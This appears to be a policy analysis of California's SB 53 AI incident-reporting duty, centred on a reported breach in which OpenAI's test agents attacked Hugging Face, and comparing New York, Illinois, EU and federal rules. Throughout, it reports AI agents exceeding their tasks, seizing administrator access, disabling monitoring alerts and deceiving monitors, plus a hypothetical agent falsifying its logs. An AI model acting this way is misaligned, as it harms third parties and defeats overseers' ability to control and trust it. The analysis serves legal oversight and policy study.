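| What must the event show? | Materially increased catastrophic risk | A demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm |
| Smallest amount of damage that counts as catastrophic | More than $1 billion | $500 million |
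| Deadline for reporting | 15 days | 72 hours |

The breach fits two of SB 1047's four descriptions of an AI safety incident. First, the agents acted autonomously and beyond their users' request, since OpenAI's testers had asked the models to attack practice targets, not Hugging Face. Second, the controls meant to contain the agents failed, and the failure seems "critical" because it let hundreds of them attack another company. Both models would probably have fallen under the bill, which applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train.

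Wiener's claim is less secure on risk, because SB 1047 required that the incident itself increase the risk of critical harm. The better reading is that the risk of serious damage rose while the agents had administrator access to Hugging Face's systems and nobody at OpenAI knew. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 1047 in 2024 as a framework for oversight in the face of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems", which supports this reading. But OpenAI could have argued that the breach only revealed an existing danger, which fell once the company had shut the model down.

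Wiener is probably right that SB 1047 would have covered the breach, although the bill's wording left room for dispute. The argument for coverage is stronger under SB 1047 than under SB 53 because SB 1047 did not require deception and had no exception for evaluations.

The state would not have learned of the breach much sooner if OpenAI had been required to report it. SB 1047 would have given OpenAI 72 hours from when it learned of the incident or knew enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. If that period began on 20 July, the report would have been due on 23 July, two days after OpenAI told the public.

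The earlier warning signs might have mattered more. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. If this counted as a critical failure of controls that increased the risk of serious harm, OpenAI would have had to tell the Attorney General by 8 July, three days before the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's systems. That is a broad reading of the bill, and OpenAI says the leaders of its response did not yet understand what the agents' message board meant.

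## Who enforces the duty, and is anyone complying?

Only California's Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalty for failing to report a critical safety incident, and only from a large frontier developer. The maximum is $1 million per violation. Attorney General Rob Bonta does not appear to have sought that penalty from anyone, although he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in November 2026 under older laws. Outsiders cannot tell whether developers are complying, because nobody has published how many reports they have filed.

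### The penalty

A large frontier developer is liable for a penalty if it fails to report an incident as the act requires, fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement that the act prohibits, or breaks its own safety framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and has no minimum. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the final text cut fines for "catastrophic" incidents to $1 million, from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill.

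A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies it can apply to, those with $500 million in revenue, and is negligible for the biggest developers. A company deciding whether to report would probably worry more about the lawsuit, in which the state could demand documents and question employees under oath.

The act does not explain how to count violations. If a large developer learns that its runaway agent has injured a hospital patient and is about to injure more, and tells nobody, it misses both the 24-hour disclosure and the 15-day report. The penalty clause covers the whole section containing these duties, so Bonta could argue for two violations and up to $2 million. If the developer had promised in its framework to alert the authorities, he might add a third. Each further day of silence probably would not count separately, because the act has no daily penalty.

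### Smaller developers and the Unfair Competition Law

Every frontier developer must report, but the penalty clause covers only large ones, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up could have raised $2 billion from investors and trained a frontier model, but earned only $40 million last year. If its AI agent injured someone and the start-up didn't report it, the start-up would be breaking the law, but SB 53 provides no penalty. The penalty clause could cover the same start-up if it belonged to a much larger company, because affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million.

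This gap is hard to justify. The penalty already varies with severity, and legislators could have set a lower maximum for smaller developers if they wanted to spare them ruinous fines. A well-funded start-up may also have fewer safety staff than OpenAI or Google, and so need a stronger incentive to take reporting seriously.

Bonta might be able to act against the start-up under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. State courts have often let plaintiffs treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice, and SB 53 leaves remedies under existing law intact. A court could then order the start-up to report. The start-up would argue that the Legislature deliberately left smaller developers out of the penalty clause, and it is unclear who would win. Any penalty would be small, because the Unfair Competition Law sets it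 at $2,500 per violation.

Private groups can sue under the same law, but they cannot collect civil penalties and must show that they lost money or property. Four advocacy groups did so in November 2026. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they asked a San Francisco court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, arguing that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm from their AI systems. Their case is much broader than incident reporting. A narrower suit could in principle rest on a failure to report, but the group suing would first have to learn that a developer had not reported an incident.

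### Why a failure to report is hard to detect

To prove a violation, Bonta would have to show that a critical safety incident happened, that the developer discovered it, and that no report arrived in time. Cal OES can tell him whether it received a report. Evidence of the incident and its discovery will usually be inside the company, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to look for it there.

Because the state keeps the reports confidential, journalists and outside researchers cannot tell whether a company has told Cal OES about an incident it announced publicly, or whether it has reported incidents it never announced.

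Deception by a model is especially hard to detect from outside the company. If a model sends false information to its developer's internal monitoring system, a few engineers may be the only people who see it.

A developer may have a defence even if the state learns of an unreported incident. It can argue that it had not discovered the incident, or that its lawyers had reasonably concluded that the incident did not demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 does not require developers to record the incidents they decide not to report, so these decisions are difficult to check later.

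OpenAI's case gives some idea of how many incidents a company can leave undisclosed. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Most of the others probably did not have to be reported, since a loss of control must be reported only if it kills or injures someone. But the state learned the total by investigating the company, and would otherwise have had little basis for asking whether any of them qualified.

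### Whistleblowers

Employees are the most likely to know about an unreported incident. SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer, large or small, from retaliating against a "covered employee" who raises certain concerns. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The employee can take these concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem.

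The protection applies when an employee has "reasonable cause to believe" either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53, which includes failing to report an incident. This standard is important because the definition of an incident is so vague. An engineer who sincerely and reasonably thinks that a model's behaviour was reportable deception is protected even if a court later disagrees.

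SB 53 does not list Cal OES among those to whom a covered employee can make a protected report. An employee who reported an incident through the agency's public portal would have to rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, an older law that protects employees in any role who tell a government agency about a violation of law. SB 53 expressly preserves that law.

| What the person reports to the Attorney General | Covered employee | Other employee | Contractor |
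|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hid a reportable incident | Protected by SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Protected by section 1102.5 | Not protected by SB 53 |
| The developer is creating a catastrophic danger but breaking no law | Protected by SB 53 | Not protected by SB 53 | Not protected by SB 53 |

Critics object that late amendments excluded too many people. In early drafts, any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer could qualify, according to the San Francisco Public Press, which found that the restrictions entered the bill between 2 and 5 September 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had recommended covering contractors and third parties as well as employees. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers and had supported an early draft, told the Public Press that it found the narrowing "concerning".

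Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He told the paper that companies had feared insiders would reveal trade secrets, and that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly. This concern is reasonable for disclosures to the press, which SB 53 never protected, but it is a much weaker argument against letting a contractor speak to the Attorney General.

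For unreported incidents, the narrowing matters less than the critics suggest, because any employee can report a violation under section 1102.5. The exclusion of contractors is more serious, since they often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the San Francisco Public Press. A contractor who reviewed transcripts of an agent's work might be the first person to notice that the agent had falsified them, and SB 53 would not stop the developer from ending the contract if the contractor reported it.

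The statute does not support the paper's further claim that protection mostly begins only after someone has died or been injured. The harm requirements are in the definition of a critical safety incident, which helps determine who counts as a covered employee but does not limit what that employee may disclose. A covered employee can warn of a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt. The criticism is stronger for smaller dangers. If an employee believes that a model might kill ten people, the risk is not "catastrophic", and a warning about it is protected only if the developer is also breaking a law.

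The protection is fairly strong for those it covers. An employee who sues for retaliation only has to show that the disclosure was a contributing factor in the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A court can temporarily block the punishment while the case proceeds, and can make a losing developer pay the employee's legal fees.

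SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for disclosures. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a disclosure, and must share disclosures at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any who are accused. The channel could help the state prove a failure to report. If an employee used it to describe an incident in March, the company would struggle to claim that it discovered the incident in June.

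### What is known about compliance

Neither Cal OES nor any developer appears to have said how many critical safety incidents companies reported in 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose Assembly committee helped write the duty, said at the 10 August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

Cal OES's annual report, due on 1 January 2027, may give the first official count of incident reports. From the same date, the Attorney General must publish an anonymized yearly report on disclosures from covered employees. A low number in either would be hard to interpret. If Cal OES received no incident reports, the companies might have hidden incidents, or they might have had none that met the act's narrow definition.

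The incidents that companies have announced do not settle whether they are complying, but one of OpenAI's disclosures deserves more attention. According to Bonta's complaint, as described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the company reported in early October 2026 that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

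If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply, which would remove one obstacle to treating the Hugging Face breach as reportable. It would still be unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or simply switched something off, and whether their behaviour demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk. OpenAI may have reported the matter to Cal OES.

### The Midas Project's complaints

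Outside groups have had more success checking the documents that SB 53 requires companies to publish. In February 2026 and again in September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, publicly accused OpenAI of violating the act. Both complaints concern safety frameworks and risk assessments, not a failure to report an incident.

The February complaint was about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating triggered special safeguards against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

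OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and the judgment of its internal safety advisers indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

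OpenAI is in a poor position to complain about ambiguity, because it wrote the framework and could have clarified the wording before it released the model. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for breaking a framework. Still, a court would have to decide what the framework required before it could find a violation, and it might accept OpenAI's reading. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

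The September complaint looks harder to answer. In May 2026 OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet SB 53's requirements. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model and give it a tier from one to three for each of four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations during the year.

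OpenAI again said it was confident that it was complying. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older Preparedness Framework. However, the Midas Project says this framework includes no assessment of loss of control, so those assessments could not have covered everything OpenAI had promised.

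SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework and to publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it makes under that framework. OpenAI seems to have broken the first requirement if it never assessed these models for loss of control, or the second if it made the assessments but left them out of its published reports. OpenAI's best argument may be that the new framework only describes its older practices, but a commitment to assign tiers is difficult to read that way.

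Missing assessments could also make incidents harder to classify. Without a tier for loss of control, OpenAI and the state would have no agreed baseline for judging whether a model's deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

### The Attorney General's case against OpenAI

In September 2026, Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach. On 30 September, he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena covering incidents resulting from the company's operations and its models (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the notice, his department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

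On 16 November the California Attorney General sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. In the announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring.

The suit rests on two older laws. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares, but not SB 53. Bonta could still use a violation of SB 53 to show that OpenAI's practices were "unlawful". But the civil penalties he seeks are the $2,500 ones under the Unfair Competition Law, and press accounts of the case by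 Xinhua, Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, and Lecher (2026) in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* do not mention SB 53.

Some of the allegations nonetheless overlap with SB 53. Bonta claims that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 penalizes large developers for breaking their published frameworks and for making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", which is close to the act's description of reportable deception. Even if he proved this, OpenAI would have had to report the deception only if it also demonstrated greater catastrophic risk.

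Bonta does not seem to have explained why he chose the older laws, but there are plausible reasons. Cal OES had already told legislators that the breach fell below the reporting threshold, which would have made it harder to argue that OpenAI should have reported it. SB 53 also provides only for a penalty, whereas under the older laws Bonta has asked the court to make OpenAI change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The penalties under those laws could also be large. Matching SB 53's maximum for one violation would take 400 violations at $2,500 each, but the court might count a misleading statement to many customers as many violations.

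Much of the complaint accuses OpenAI of withholding information. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that describe selected incidents only in general terms, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A subpoena is much stronger than any tool SB 53 gives Cal OES, which can only ask for information. If Bonta's account is accurate, the agency should expect to learn even less from a reluctant company.

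OpenAI denies that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that it had engaged "constructively" with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the breach, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. He also objected that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed intrusions by their own models, but those disclosures do not address the claim that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate.

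The allegations remain unproven. If the case goes ahead, the court could order OpenAI to hand over detailed records of the 80 or more incidents. Bonta could then check whether any injured someone or involved a model deceiving the company. He could still seek SB 53's penalty for any that OpenAI should have reported.

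## How does California's duty compare with those of New York, Illinois, the EU and the federal government?

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, but from 1 January 2027 they will require a report within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. The EU's duty covers more kinds of harm, requires much more detail and carries far larger fines. No federal law specifically requires AI developers to report safety incidents, and since December 2025 the White House has been trying to limit state AI laws.

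| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same | Same | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from having enough facts to reasonably believe it | 72 hours from having enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
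| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
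| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

The penalties in all three states apply only to large frontier developers.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it to follow California's law. The rewritten act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) has the same four categories of incident as SB 53, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three laws therefore share the weaknesses in California's definition. Arnold and Llerena found the Hugging Face breach equally hard to fit into any of the three laws.

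Hochul had also proposed California's 15-day deadline. Legislators insisted on 72 hours and on a duty to report when a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

The "reasonable belief" wording makes it harder to delay a report by delaying the legal analysis. In the earlier example of a coding agent that falsified its logs, an engineer found the deception on 20 June and the company's lawyers classified it as a critical safety incident on 2 July. Illinois would require the report by 23 June, while California's deadline would be 5 July or 17 July, depending on which date counted as discovery.

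New York's text is less clear than Illinois's. Its 72-hour period runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred "or" from when it has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has, and the act does not specify which applies if the dates differ. A developer could argue for the later date, but that argument should fail because it would leave the reasonable-belief test with almost no effect.

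The states also require developers to report to different kinds of agencies. In New York, reports go to a new office within the state's banking and insurance regulator. Illinois requires developers to report to both its emergency management agency and its Attorney General, so the official who can sue for penalties sees every report. In California, the Attorney General sees a report only if Cal OES passes it on.

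New York's office has several powers and duties that Cal OES lacks. It can write rules to implement the state's act, and may consider requiring more information from developers after an incident. It can give other government bodies summaries of the risk from developers' internal use of their models. It must publish a list of the large frontier developers registered with it, and it charges them for the cost of running the system. Illinois will also publish a list and charge fees.

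New York originally set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The rewrite cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same reduced penalties in its engrossed text, the version that left the state Senate. A large developer that hid three incidents could owe up to $3 million in California and $7 million in each of the other two states.

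Some accounts of the Illinois law are misleading about when incident reporting begins and which incidents count. The section on incidents has no separate start date, so it takes effect with the rest of the act on 1 January 2027. A sentence in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) could be read as delaying reports until 1 January 2028, the date the act sets for publishing a safety framework and for annual independent audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit requirement as the first by a state. Three of the act's four categories of incident require harm that has already happened, although the Daily Herald, a newspaper in the Chicago suburbs, reported that developers must disclose incidents that "could cause harm".

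From January 2027, California's longer deadline will matter less to the largest companies. Their models will almost certainly be operating in all three states, so they will have to report an incident to New York and Illinois within 72 hours anyway. They could still wait another 12 days before reporting it to Cal OES, but it is hard to see what they would gain.

### The EU's duty

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

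A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU's definition is much broader than SB 53's. If a chatbot gave a patient bad medical advice and the patient died, the developer might have to report the death in the EU. It would not have to in California, because nobody lost control of the model and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. An incident in which an agent caused $200 million of property damage without hurting anyone could also qualify in the EU, where the damage does not have to reach $1 billion.

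The AI Act itself sets no fixed deadline for these reports. The deadlines are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the act. They depend on what the model's involvement led to:

| Result | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
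| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

In the EU, the reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident, or thinks it reasonably likely. The developer then has ten days to report a death but only five to report a cybersecurity breach, probably because a breach or a failing power grid can get worse while officials wait, and an early warning may help them contain it. New York and Illinois will give developers three days to report a death.

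The greatest difference is in what a report contains. A developer that has signed the code must identify the model, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and its own response, and must recommend anything it thinks the authorities should do. It must update the report at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyze the root cause and any pattern of related near misses. SB 53 requires four short answers and lets the developer decide whether to send updates. The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

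Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaking these rules. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

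Constantin (2026) wrote in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, but that lawyers disagreed about the act's scope. Euronews first reported the investigation in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

Hennis (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI had filed a report in Europe that the EU AI Act might not have required. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv for *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report on a separate incident known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv added that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

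Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable in the EU but that future incidents may not be. Unreleased models are one possible gap, because the AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A few of the agents in the breach ran on a model that was already public. If every agent had run on OpenAI's unreleased model, the company would have had a stronger argument that the act did not apply.

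The EU AI Act does not make clear whether events before a model's release can count as serious incidents. Recital 115, part of the act's explanatory introduction, refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model", which suggests that they can. SB 53 is clearer, since it covers models that a developer uses only internally.

The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents offers little help to developers of general-purpose models. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medicine or hiring, and does not address the separate duty for general-purpose models, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

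### A theft of weights that injures nobody

Suppose hackers copy the weights of a frontier model that its developer sells in the United States and Europe. The developer confirms the theft on 1 March 2027, and nobody has been hurt. On 10 April it learns that the thieves have used the model in an attack that seriously injured someone.

| | Report of the theft alone | Report after the injury |
|---|---|---|
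| California | Not required | Due 25 April |
| New York | Not required | Due 13 April |
| Illinois | Not required | Due 13 April |
| EU, if the developer has signed the code | Due 6 March | Due 25 April |

None of the three states requires a report in March, because each counts a theft of model weights as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York's and Illinois's shorter deadlines therefore make no difference. For almost six weeks, a developer could comply with all three laws without telling any of the states that criminals had its model.

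The EU code explicitly counts the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is hurt. A developer could still argue that a harmless theft is not a serious incident and need not be reported, because the code's glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and the act defines a serious incident by its harm. This argument is weak, since it would make the five-day rule largely pointless for stolen weights. Even so, the EU's coverage of harmless thefts depends more on a voluntary code than on the act.

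A company that has not signed the code, such as Meta, which declined to in July 2025, would have more room to argue about whether losing control of its weights was "serious harm to property". The weights might be worth billions of dollars, but the company would still have its own copy.

No AI-specific law would entitle a federal agency to a report. If the developer were listed on a US stock exchange, it might have to tell investors, because a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. That rule protects shareholders, so it might not cover a theft that is very dangerous to the public but unimportant to a giant company's finances. A privately held developer would have no such duty.

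### Complying with a federal rule instead

SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own. Under the section that CounselStack reproduces, Cal OES may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose. The federal rule must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. It does not have to require a report to California.

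A developer that wants to use the federal route must declare this to Cal OES. It then counts as complying with California's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard. The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the designation. Cal OES must revoke the designation if the federal document no longer meets the conditions.

A developer violates SB 53 if it declares that it will follow a federal standard designated by Cal OES and then falls short of it. California's Attorney General could then sue over a federal document that the federal government could not enforce. For example, a federal agency might publish voluntary guidance asking for reports within 72 hours, and Cal OES might designate it. If a large developer declared that it would follow the guidance but reported an incident after ten days, it would violate SB 53 despite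 meeting California's ordinary deadline.

Cal OES does not appear to have designated any federal rules, and there is no obvious candidate. A general cybersecurity rule would be a poor match because it would probably not cover a model that deceives its developer inside the company. The EU's rules are stricter in many respects, but Cal OES cannot designate them because they are not federal.

The clause's one serious defect is that if every developer chose to report to the federal government, Cal OES might receive no incident reports and have nothing to put in its annual summary. Cal OES would still receive the summaries of risk from internal use, because a different section requires them. New York has a similar clause but avoids this problem by requiring developers to send its office a copy of each federal report at the same time.

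Illinois's emergency management agency must designate any federal documents that qualify, whereas California's and New York's agencies may choose not to. But a federal document qualifies in Illinois only if it also requires independent audits comparable to the state's own. A federal rule that dealt only with incident reports might therefore qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois, where developers would still have to report separately.

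### Washington in December 2026

The equivalence clause works only with California's consent. Congress could override, or "preempt", SB 53 without that consent, because valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law under the US Constitution. It has not done so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that sought to limit state AI laws without Congress, through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, the IAPP reported. The order could not repeal SB 53. To block SB 53, the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the act violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. Losing broadband money would put pressure on California but would not change developers' duties. In November 2026 California was still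 planning to extend the act.

The part of the order closest to incident reporting directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. No such standard appears to be in force. The commission regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet networks, so a state could reasonably question whether it has any authority over AI developers.

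The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, does not appear to include a duty to report incidents. It is a set of voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter, so it could not preempt SB 53. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. If those standards covered incident reporting in enough detail, Cal OES could consider designating them as a guidance document.

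A bill in Congress is the more serious threat to SB 53. In October 2026 Politico published a draft, which Anthropic had been circulating among legislators, that would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web. The effect on incident reporting would depend on that wording. A clause that overrode only state rules on testing models might leave SB 53's reporting duty in place, while one that covered all state regulation of catastrophic AI risk would probably end it.

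### One national rule or several state ones?

A single national rule would let a developer deal with one definition, one deadline and one recipient during a crisis. It would also send reports to officials who can act on them. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to take the lead on serious national security concerns, and they note that it did so with Anthropic's Mythos model. A stolen model or an escaped agent is unlikely to stay within one state, and a federal agency could warn companies everywhere at once. Having one recipient would also leave fewer copies of a sensitive report for someone to steal.

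California, New York and Illinois define incidents the same way and ask for nearly the same information, so a developer could write one short report and send it to all three within 72 hours. The Trump administration's main complaint about state laws is that they form what the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls a "fragmented patchwork". That is not yet much of a problem for incident reporting, but the complaint would be stronger if California widened its definition and the other two states did not.

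Defenders of state rules point to the lack of a federal one. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she said the federal government did not care about protecting people from AI's harms. Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, which governments made trustworthy by building safeguards. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, no AI-specific law would entitle any American official to be told about even a catastrophic incident.

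States can also try different rules and find out which work. In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, Scott Singer and colleagues argue that California's experience can provide evidence for federal policy. By the end of 2027, Congress could compare a 15-day deadline with a 72-hour one, and an emergency agency with a financial regulator. But Congress will learn little from that comparison if the narrow definition the states share produces hardly any reports.

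On balance, a national duty would be better than three state ones if it were at least as strict and states kept access to the reports. New York's requirement to send the state a copy is a simple way to preserve that access. Preemption without a federal duty would be worse than the present overlap, which requires a developer to do little more than send the same few paragraphs to several agencies.

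## Should more incidents be reportable?

Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI, two writers for the legal institute LawAI, Governor Newsom and his elected successor have called for California to widen the reporting duty. The narrowest proposal would add incidents of AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems, while the broadest would cover almost any event that taught officials something new about the risks. None had become law by early December 2026. There is a strong case for adding several kinds of event that hurt nobody, but only if the Legislature defines them more precisely than most of the proposals do.

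### What the proposals would add

Arnold and Llerena, writing for LawAI in July 2026, made the most detailed proposal. At a minimum, they would have developers report model theft and loss of control even if no harm followed. But they do not want reporting to depend on concepts such as loss of control and deception, which are hard to prove. Instead, developers would mainly report events likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. An event could qualify if it was unexpected, indicated advanced ability in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or revealed a failure of safety or security.

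A test this broad would be burdensome if every report took weeks to prepare, so Arnold and Llerena would ask for only a light report on most events and keep today's narrow categories for more onerous disclosures. They would also give an agency narrow authority to write rules, so that it could add new types of event and drop those it understands well.

OpenAI made its proposal in a LinkedIn post on 21 August. Eighteen days earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI was the first major AI lab to ask for changes to SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise" that party's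 confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

The proposal would mainly create a duty to monitor. A developer that detected such conduct would presumably have to report it, since the state would otherwise learn nothing from the monitoring. But press accounts of the proposal don't mention a deadline or required contents for the report.

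Extending SB 53 to models in training also matters less than it seems to. The act already applies to internal use, and Cal OES did not excuse the breach on the ground that one of the models was unreleased. OpenAI's amendment would remove some doubt about whether a model partway through training counts as a frontier model, since such a model may not yet have used 10^26 operations. The more important change is that an incident could be reportable even if nobody was hurt.

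On 18 September, Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The agency was to consider updating the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", covering those that large developers had recently reported. The governor cannot change the definition by order, and he asked only whether such amendments would be feasible and effective. But any new definition that followed his wording would have to cover the summer's hacks.

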